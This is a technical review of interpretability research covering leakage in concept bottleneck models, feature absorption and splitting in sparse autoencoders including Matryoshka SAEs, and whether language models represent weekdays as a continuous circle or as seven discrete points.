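Here z is the image network's output, W_c turns it into concept values, and W_f turns those into a label. If there are enough concepts, the product W_f W_c can be any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Models of this kind exceeded 85% accuracy on a set of everyday images when their "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

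Tapli and colleagues insert a nonlinear layer into the first stage so that the two stages no longer collapse into one. This does not stop leakage in general, since the digit model that reached 69% had nonlinear layers in both stages.

### Repairs and their costs

Hard values are the most direct repair, but they limit accuracy to what the named concepts can determine, which is 75% in the constructed example and about 12% on PartImageNet. Where the concepts are sufficient, a better concept predictor can recover the lost accuracy. Havasi and colleagues built one that predicts the concepts in order, using the earlier ones to predict the later ones. On the birds, it identified 81.7% of the species and got every concept right in 81.4% of photographs. By their timings, it took about five times as long to train as the soft models.

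Another approach keeps soft values but penalises the extra information in them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes between a value that contains all the information about its concept and one that contains no other information. Ordinary training encourages only the first. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises information about the image while preserving information about the label, and reports higher accuracy and much less leakage on three benchmarks. However, such a penalty is unlikely to remove the striped tail from the constructed example, because the tail is information about the label. Alshami and colleagues included a soft model designed to keep its concept values minimal, and it still reached 72% on PartImageNet.

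If concepts are missing, the designer can add a side channel, which is one or more unnamed values that the network can use to carry any information. Mahinpei and colleagues added one soft value in the three-number experiment, but it did not reliably represent the missing concept, and the two named values continued to leak. Havasi and colleagues had more success by making all the values hard, so that the named ones had no spare digits to carry other information. When they trained on only some of the bird concepts, adding 100 unnamed values made the hard model as accurate as the leaky soft one, and corrections still worked.

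The side channel weakens the guarantee that the named concepts explain the prediction. Havasi and colleagues estimate the size of this problem with a completeness score, the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. In the constructed example, the score is 0.5. Their model can predict without the side channel when a user needs a full explanation, but it then loses the accuracy that the channel added.

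Naming the missing concept is the only repair that makes the missing information readable. A program could use recorded attributes to construct the count that solved the robot problem, but a striped tail needs new annotations. The bird data contains 11,788 photographs, so each new concept requires that many judgements, or at least one per species if the annotators ignore differences between individual birds. Somebody also has to realise which concept is missing. Language models can propose concepts with little human effort, but the Roman law result shows that high accuracy does not confirm that the proposals are relevant.

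### Leakage that leaves corrections intact

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete and few people will use a model that gives up much of its accuracy. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies the information that the named concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes.

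In the constructed example, a third, unnamed value could be 1 when the tail is striped and 0 otherwise. The named values would then be plain 0s and 1s, and the second stage would output "yes" if the three values add up to more than 1.5. This model is always right, and correcting a mistake about the wings changes the output as it should.

To encourage this separation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that measures how well the model predicts the label when every named concept is set to its true value. On the birds, with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values, the resulting model reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained model without a side channel. It predicted the named concepts about equally well and benefited more from corrections, whereas some other leaky designs hardly responded to them. The two models also used the concepts similarly, sharing on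 average 4.3 of the five values with the largest weights for each species. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is a good defence of leakage for users who only want to correct predictions, but a weaker one for users who want to understand them. Someone who sees only the wings and the beak still cannot tell why two birds with the same values get different predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. Incomplete concepts cannot fully explain the correct label, but they do account for the predictions of a hard model without a side channel, including the wrong ones. Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges that leakage can make corrections much less effective when new images differ from the training data, which is when a model is likely to make more mistakes.

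## General and specific concepts in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), unlike a concept bottleneck model, is trained without concepts chosen in advance, so a person has to name its latents afterward. Naming them is harder when concepts are nested, as commas are within punctuation marks and the word "short" is within words that start with S. The SAE could have latents for the general concept, the specific ones, or both, and the sparsity penalty influences which it learns.

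### From one latent to several

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of different sizes on a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

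One of the three latents responded mainly to letters in base64 strings and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Separating digits from letters makes sense because two digits in a row would form a single token. A token with one digit is therefore never followed by another digit, and the digit latent makes the model less likely to predict one. Together, the three latents in the larger dictionary seem to cover the same inputs as the original one, but in more detail.

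Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an idealised set of features, which a smaller dictionary summarises. If so, the choice of size would matter less than one might expect. They also noticed that latents at one size can both split and merge at the next, so the latents don't form a simple tree.

### A latent with exceptions

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a more harmful kind of splitting, which they call absorption. In the harmless kind, an SAE might have one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l, and anyone interested in the letter can use both. In absorption, a latent seems to represent a general concept but does not activate in some cases where the concept applies. A more specific latent activates instead, and its direction includes the general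 concept's direction.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. Someone labelling that latent would probably still call it "female words", and might wrongly conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a girl's name.

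The latent's true meaning is "female words except Lily and Sue", so it works like the last rule in a rule list. But a rule list shows the exceptions above the rule, while in a dictionary they are somewhere among thousands of other latents, with nothing linking them to this one.

### Why training produces the exceptions

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption can lower the training loss. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "is the word short". The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Because "short" always starts with S, the activations can be u alone, u + v or neither, but never v alone. Consider an SAE with a general and a specific latent, whose encoder weights w and dictionary directions d are

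$$w_1 = u - \delta v, \qquad w_2 = v, \qquad d_1 = u, \qquad d_2 = v + \delta u.$$

The degree of absorption is δ. When δ is 0, each latent has its own direction, and when δ is 1, the specific latent's direction includes all of the general latent's direction.

If the input is u, the general latent has the value 1, the specific latent has the value 0, and the reconstruction is u. If the input is u + v, the general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is then

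$$(1-\delta)u + (v + \delta u) = u + v.$$

The SAE therefore rebuilds both inputs perfectly, whatever δ is. The sparsity penalty is different, because the latents add up to 2 − δ when the input is u + v. If p is the probability of u alone and q the probability of u + v, the average penalty is

$$\lambda\,[\,p + q(2-\delta)\,].$$

This is smallest when δ is 1, so training favours full absorption. Suppose the general concept occurs in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. The table shows the values of the general and specific latents, in that order.

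| Input | Share of inputs | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| General concept only | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both concepts | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average sum | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Absorption reduces the penalty by a sixth if, as in the proof, the specific latent's direction can grow longer as it absorbs the general one. The standard training method keeps every direction at length 1, so the latent must have a value of about 1.41 instead of 1 when both concepts occur. The average sum with full absorption is then 0.27, still less than the 0.30 without absorption.

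*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term of the loss is directly tied to the network's behaviour. Here that term is zero with or without absorption, so the choice between the two dictionaries depends only on the penalty. The exception for "short" is therefore not evidence of how the network treats the word.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four known directions. When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature occurred only with another, at the rates in the table, the SAE absorbed the general direction. The effect was weaker when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. In that case, the general latent had a value of 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when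 the general one occurred alone.

Many newer SAEs have no sparsity penalty. For example, a BatchTopK SAE keeps only the largest latent values across a batch of inputs, which sets the average number of active latents per input. Absorption still helps in these SAEs because it allows another latent to be active, which can improve the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in an SAE of this kind.

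Pressure for sparsity can also remove the specific concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this, as when one shared direction for fruit replaces separate ones for apple, banana and pear. Suppose that k specific concepts are present at once, that each active latent costs λ, and that each concept differs from the shared direction by a component of size α. Using k specific latents costs kλ and gives no error, while one shared latent costs λ and gives an error of kα². The shared latent is cheaper when

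$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

On synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15% of this value in all 30 settings tested. The formula has no finite value for k = 1, so it does not apply to the first-letter example, where each word is present on its own.

### First letters in a language model

Measuring absorption in real language models requires a concept with a known answer for every input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, a few examples of words followed by their first letters and then a new word, and the model was good at naming the new word's first letter. They recorded the model's activations at the new word and, for each letter, trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier applied directly to the activations. The probes served as the ground truth for what the model represents.

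They then looked for the corresponding latents in the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model. For each letter, one or two latents usually had directions much closer to the probe's than the rest did. None of the SAEs matched the probes' average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the letter's words that activate it). SAEs with more active latents tended to have higher recall but lower precision. The best sparsity level also differed between letters.

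One of the SAEs had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. It activated on most words starting with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as close to the probe's as the main latent's was, but its activation on "short" was about five times the main latent's usual activation. It therefore contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent usually did.

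Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer S. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The effect therefore came from the part of the latent's direction that it shared with "starts with S".

Their method for counting such cases has four steps:

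1. Find the main latents for a letter. Add a second or third latent only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that harmless splits do not count as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
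4. Count an absorption if the most important latent has a clear lead over the second and its direction has at least a slight similarity to the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. It is probably an underestimate, because the method misses cases where several latents share the general direction or where the main latent is only weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it will write the answer.

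Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on two other language models. The rate was higher in SAEs with fewer latents active per token and in those with larger dictionaries, which offer more specific latents that can absorb a general direction. Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 in an SAE with about 65,000 latents, of which 40 were active on an average token.

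These rates concern spelling, and other concepts may behave differently. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts. It counts absorption as full only if the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activations' component along the probe's direction. This rule does not depend on the model's answer, so researchers can also use it in later layers.

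### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

Absorption is already a problem for the conjecture that larger dictionaries approach an idealised set of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asking whether any dictionary size gives units that are both complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit has smaller parts).

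To test completeness, they moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on GPT-2 Small. For each latent in a larger SAE, they looked for one with a similar direction in a smaller SAE. If they found none, they called the latent novel, and adding it to the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction. If they found one, adding the larger SAE's latent usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice. These latents could instead replace their counterparts.

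Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary reconstructed activations for this phrase especially badly, so it was missing information and not just representing it more coarsely.

Larger dictionaries have a different weakness. Some of their latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents, even if the network represents colour and shape independently.

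To separate such combinations into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It described 49,152 latents with 2,304 meta-latents, using an average of four for each latent. The parts of the Albert Einstein latent were science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The last part would be expected if the Einstein latent had absorbed a first-letter direction. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time.

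This is good evidence that many latents in a large dictionary have parts, but it doesn't show that the parts are basic. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. It also has its own sparsity constraint, which could merge or split concepts in the same way. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives the right units for every purpose. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and they leave open whether basic units exist.

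### Different runs, different dictionaries

Even at a fixed size, training can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and dictionary direction both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

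SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents had a clear meaning, although on average they were harder to explain than the shared ones. For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in another run responded to something unrelated. A single dictionary can therefore lack many readable concepts that a dictionary from another run would contain.

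Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause. Absorption becomes more common when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, but the dictionaries shared more latents under both conditions. They suggest that the training loss has many local optima, and they mention that different runs might also approximate curved structures with different sets of straight directions. SAEs with a ReLU and an ordinary sparsity penalty shared more latents than those that keep a fixed number of latents active, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs had found over 90% of latents shared.

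An unstable dictionary can still reconstruct the activations well, but it is hard to defend as a list of the network's own features. If a concept has a latent in one run and none in the next, we can infer little about the network from the concept's absence in a dictionary.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the latents and divides them into nested groups. In their main experiment, the groups contained the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. Each group has to reconstruct the activations without help from the latents outside it, and training minimises the sum of the errors:

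$$\sum_{m} \left\| x - \hat{x}_m \right\|_2^2.$$

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Versions with a sparsity penalty add a penalty for each group. The small groups have few latents, so they reconstruct inputs best when those latents represent general concepts that apply to many inputs, and later latents can add the details.

The earlier calculation shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose that the first group contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". When the input is u + v, the first group on its own can only output (1 − δ)u, so its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption now increases an error as well as reducing the penalty. If both the first group and the full dictionary have a penalty of λ, the part of the loss that depends on δ is proportional to

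$$\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta,$$

which is smallest at δ = λ. With a λ of 0.1, the specific latent absorbs a tenth of the general direction instead of all of it. But this only works if the general latent belongs to an earlier group than the specific one. If both first appear in the same group, every reconstruction includes either both or neither, and full absorption is still the cheapest solution.

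Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAE with a BatchTopK SAE of the same size on Gemma 2 2B. Both averaged 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. Language-model judges rated the latents about as easy to explain as those of the BatchTopK SAE. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE kept a latent that covered female words without exceptions, along with separate latents for Lily and Sue. On most measures, Matryoshka SAEs stayed the same or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other types often got worse.

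Some of the other reported gains are less certain. Bussmann and colleagues also found large improvements on two tests from SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE evaluations. One test removes the latents for a misleading clue, such as gender, and checks whether a biased classifier improves. The other removes the latents for one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using either test. When the tests removed 500 latents, the scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The result for first letters does not depend on these two tests. It comes from the absorption test, which Chanin did not audit because it measures one specific fault rather than general quality.

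The audit also shows how hard it is to refine the method. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested groups, using three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On several of the other measures, the best version was different for each of the three seeds.

Artificial data avoids this problem because the correct features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built 16,384 features, two thirds of them arranged in trees where a specific feature can occur only with its general one. They trained several types of SAE with 4,096 latents on sums of these features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an average F1 score of up to about 0.88, and kept this lead across different tree depths and feature correlations. However,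 they reconstructed the data poorly, and when few latents were active at once, some never activated.

Probes trained with the correct labels reached an F1 score of 0.974 on the most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. The data was constructed to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, so a failure of that hypothesis cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from the small dictionary. The data has four times as many features as the SAE has latents, so the SAE tends to mix features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this realistic because a real language model probably also has more features than any SAE has latents.

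*SynthSAEBench* also tested matching-pursuit SAEs, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes as another way to extract hierarchical concepts. These SAEs choose latents one at a time. After each choice, they subtract that latent's contribution and find the direction that best fits what is left. They gave the best reconstructions of all the types tested but recovered the features poorly. Increasing the overlap between features improved reconstruction further but made recovery worse, apparently because the method was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. Ranking SAEs by reconstruction alone would therefore have placed matching-pursuit SAEs above the Matryoshka SAE.

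Despite its drawbacks, the Matryoshka method has spread beyond small experiments. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 use it and cover models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Using latents that have exceptions

Because of absorption, an inactive latent is much weaker evidence that a concept is absent than an active latent is that the concept is present. In SAEs with few active latents, a first-letter latent is usually right when it activates but misses many words that start with its letter. Such a latent can be good for finding examples of a concept, but Chanin and colleagues are concerned about applications that need a latent to catch every case, such as monitoring a model for bias or deception.

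The same limit affects attempts to change a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B give a wrong first letter by turning off the latent for the correct letter and turning on the latent for another. In some layers the edit worked well on average, but it changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others. This pattern is expected if other latents carry the letter for the unaffected words.

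If the concept is already known and labelled examples are available, a probe is usually the better tool. It can also make an SAE's output easier to interpret. Absorption moves a general direction from one latent to another but keeps it in the reconstruction, so one can add up the contributions of all active latents along the probe's direction. For "short", this sum would include the specific latent's large contribution, which the main latent's value leaves out.

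An SAE has the advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Bricken and colleagues found a distinction between base64 strings that contain ordinary text and those that do not without looking for it, and probably nobody would have labelled examples for it. They suggest using a small dictionary to find broad categories and a larger one to investigate the details. Because SAEs differ between training runs, it also makes sense to train more than one before concluding that a concept is missing.

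Absorption might help reveal which concepts are nested. In the calculation above, the general latent's dictionary direction is u but its encoder weights are u − v, so the exception is visible as the negative component −v. Chanin and colleagues suggest using such differences between encoder and dictionary to detect absorption or recover hierarchies, but warn that the differences may have other causes.

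## Days of the week in language models: a circle or seven points

An SAE treats each direction in its dictionary as a separate feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued that some features need more than one direction. Their main examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which several language models represent as points in calendar order around a circle. Researchers disagree about whether the spaces between those points represent anything in the models.

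### Why a week needs a plane

Suppose a network stored the day as a single number along one direction, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. Going to the next day would add 1, but because the week repeats, going from Sunday to Monday would subtract 6. These two neighbouring days would be further apart than any other pair. If the numbers instead rose equally fast on both sides of Monday, Sunday and Monday would be close together, but some pairs of days, such as Tuesday and Sunday, would get the same number.

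In a plane, a network can put day number d at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right).$$

All neighbouring days are then equally far apart, and "one day later" is always the same rotation, by about 51 degrees.

Each of the two coordinates is still a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear probe can read it. A weighted sum can also pick out any single day. Along the direction from the centre to Wednesday, Wednesday has the value 1, Tuesday and Thursday have 0.62, and the other days have less, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the rest.

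A feature with several dimensions is therefore different from a feature that no linear map can read. An example of the latter is whether two switches differ, in a network that stores their states along two perpendicular directions. The four combinations of states form a square, and the two in which the switches differ are at opposite corners. No weighted sum with a threshold can separate those corners from the other two.

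Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) drew a similar distinction in response to the work on circles. The linear representation hypothesis had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, meaning that they add together and grow in proportion to their intensity. A circle of weekdays contradicts only the first claim. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace.

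### Irreducible features

Two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane, so a two-dimensional plot alone does not show that a feature is two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a feature is reducible. Take the points that represent the feature's values, rotate and shift the axes in any way, and divide the coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes gives either

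$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

or

$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,q(a,b).$$

Here p is the probability distribution of the points over the inputs where the feature is active. In the first case, the two parts are independent. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example. In the second, the feature is a mixture of parts that never occur together, as in a "breed of dog" feature with a separate direction for each breed. The term δ means that b is exactly zero in a share w of cases. The remaining cases have distribution q and never overlap with these. A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes satisfies either equation.

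Real activations rarely satisfy such equations exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one part of the feature gives about the other under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. A circle meets both conditions because one coordinate always narrows the other to at most two values, and no straight line stays close to much of the circle.

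These scores give little evidence about whether the circle is filled. Seven exact points would count as a mixture under the second equation, because a line through two of the days misses the other five. But the mixture index hardly distinguishes the two cases. With the band width that Engels and colleagues use, the best band contains 29% of the cases if seven equally common days form a regular heptagon, and about 22% if the points fill the whole circle.

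### Finding and moving the circles

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for such features. Two latents would be enough to span a plane, but usually both would have to be active at once, so the sparsity penalty favours many latents with slightly different directions in the same plane. A group of latents with similar directions may therefore belong to one larger feature. The researchers sorted the latents of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 groups and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. Three of the groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. These groups came 9th, 28th and 15th in a ranking that combined the two scores. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

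In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the Mistral features in three dimensions and found that the loops, which look like flat circles in two-dimensional plots, also weave up and down.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

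The researchers then intervened on Llama and Mistral. At the word "Monday", for example, they replaced the model's position on the circle with the position for Thursday and set the rest of the activations at that word to their average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in all the activations from a question about Thursday. The circle therefore carries nearly all the information the models use about the starting day.

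In Mistral, they also moved the point inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended on the angle. However, they recorded only the model's top-ranked day, which is always one of seven, so the experiment could not detect anything between two days.

Engels and colleagues noted that the representations cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. They looked for intermediate values by adding "very early" or "very late" before the day, which shifted Mistral's representation towards the previous or the next day. *Circuits Updates* had already said that if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be a reason to regard the circle as one continuous feature instead of a collection of one-dimensional ones.

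### Steering along a fitted curve

Steering a model means changing its activations during a computation and observing how its output changes. The usual method moves the activations in a straight line, but a straight line between two points on a circle passes through the circle's interior. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) instead moved the activations along a manifold, in this case a closed curve through the days of the week.

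Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activations at layer 28 of 32, just before the answer. They grouped the activations by the correct day, averaged each group, and fitted a smooth curve (a spline) through the seven averages. When they steered the activations along this curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering in a straight line instead made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

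Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's outputs were from its usual ones. The average distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along straight lines for weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months. They then searched for activations that would produce a smooth series of outputs, and the resulting paths looked more like the curve than like straight lines.

These results are good evidence against steering through the middle of the circle, but weaker evidence that the arcs between the days mean something. Wurgaft and colleagues represented the model's usual outputs by a second spline, fitted through the seven average outputs, so an output halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday counts as natural if it lies near that spline, even if the model never produces it without steering.

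The same study includes a case in which the intermediate values have a clear meaning. A small network predicted the next video frame of a car in a valley, and the researchers fitted a curve through its activations for different positions of the car. Points along the curve produced images of the car at intermediate positions, while points on a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous images. The car moves continuously from one position to the next, but it is less clear what a point between Tuesday and Wednesday would represent.

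### Looking between the days

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, looked for meaning in those arcs and found none. They fitted the ring as Wurgaft and colleagues did, but used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activation at the day's name along the ring at layer 2 and observed the effect at the end of the sentence. Equal steps along the ring changed the model's output very little near each day and much more between days.

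They also measured how strongly layer 28 responds to small changes at layer 2. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small step along the ring had about 3.7 times as much effect between the days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so the pattern suggests seven separate states. Combining the effects of steps in all directions reduced the ratio to 1.12 in Llama and 1.30 in Mistral, and nearly eliminated the contrast in GPT-2 XL.

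The time of day is the most obvious candidate for something between two days. If the ring represented time continuously, the hours of each day would spread over an arc of about 51 degrees, or about 26 degrees on either side of the day's centre. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that combined a clock time with a day and measured the angle at the day's name. Early hours shifted the representation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represents the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the ring, which contained only 0.2% of the variation between hours.

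A small shift could still matter to the model, so the researchers tested its effect on sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which the model completed with a time. Moving the representation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. They then moved it the same distance in a direction that lies off the ring and distinguishes "late" from "early". This made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they moved it.

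A position between two days could also mean that the model is unsure which day is correct. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the representations moved 21–27% closer to the centre of the ring but stayed near the spoke of one day or the other. This was clearest for days two or three apart, because in some of the tests the spokes of neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly.

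Finally, the researchers checked whether ordinary text fills the arcs for a reason they had not considered. They recorded the activations for 32,799 web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day. The points for each day were widely scattered and spread into the spaces between days. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and found that most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the typical distance of a point from the centre of its day's cluster from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the ring, leaving seven distinct clusters.

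### Early and late layers

Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth results of Wurgaft and colleagues to steering near the output. There, the network converts activations fairly directly into a score for each possible next word, so a gradual change in the activations produces a gradual change in the probabilities. When the change is made at layer 2, the many later layers can suppress small differences near a day and amplify those between days.

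To test this, they repeated the measurements on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Steering at the day's name at layer 2 again produced steps, whereas steering at the answer position at layer 28 produced smooth changes. Besides the difference in depth, the first intervention acts on the day the model starts from, while the second acts on an activation that already contains the day it is about to output. Steering to a point halfway between two answers can split the probability between them even if the model never represents a day halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

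The case for seven separate states still has gaps. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what causes regions of low sensitivity or whether they reliably mark the activations that occur in ordinary text. Part of the staircase comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, although a weaker pattern remains when those scores are excluded. The high sensitivity between days could also be specific to the spline, since another curve might pass through different activations. Because a week has seven named days, its representation may be unusually likely to be discrete. The researchers leave tests of continuous concepts, such as colour, to future work.

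Their results are consistent with the claim that the weekday feature needs more than one dimension, since seven points at the corners of a heptagon need a plane to preserve their cyclic order. But the results contradict the further claim that the model represents a continuous range of values between the corners.

### Adding without the circle

Even if the arcs between the days are empty, a model could use the circle for arithmetic by rotating from one day to another. "Two days after Monday" would be a rotation of two sevenths of a turn. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B instead works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

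The addition happens at layer 18, at the last word of the question. Replacing a small part of the model's activations just before this step changed its starting day or month over 95% of the time. Just after the step, the success rate for months was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests the model had already combined the month with the number to be added. But the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

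Feucht and colleagues then swapped intermediate results between problems. When they copied the result for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March, which has only one place on the circle of months. The model therefore computed the sum before the month.

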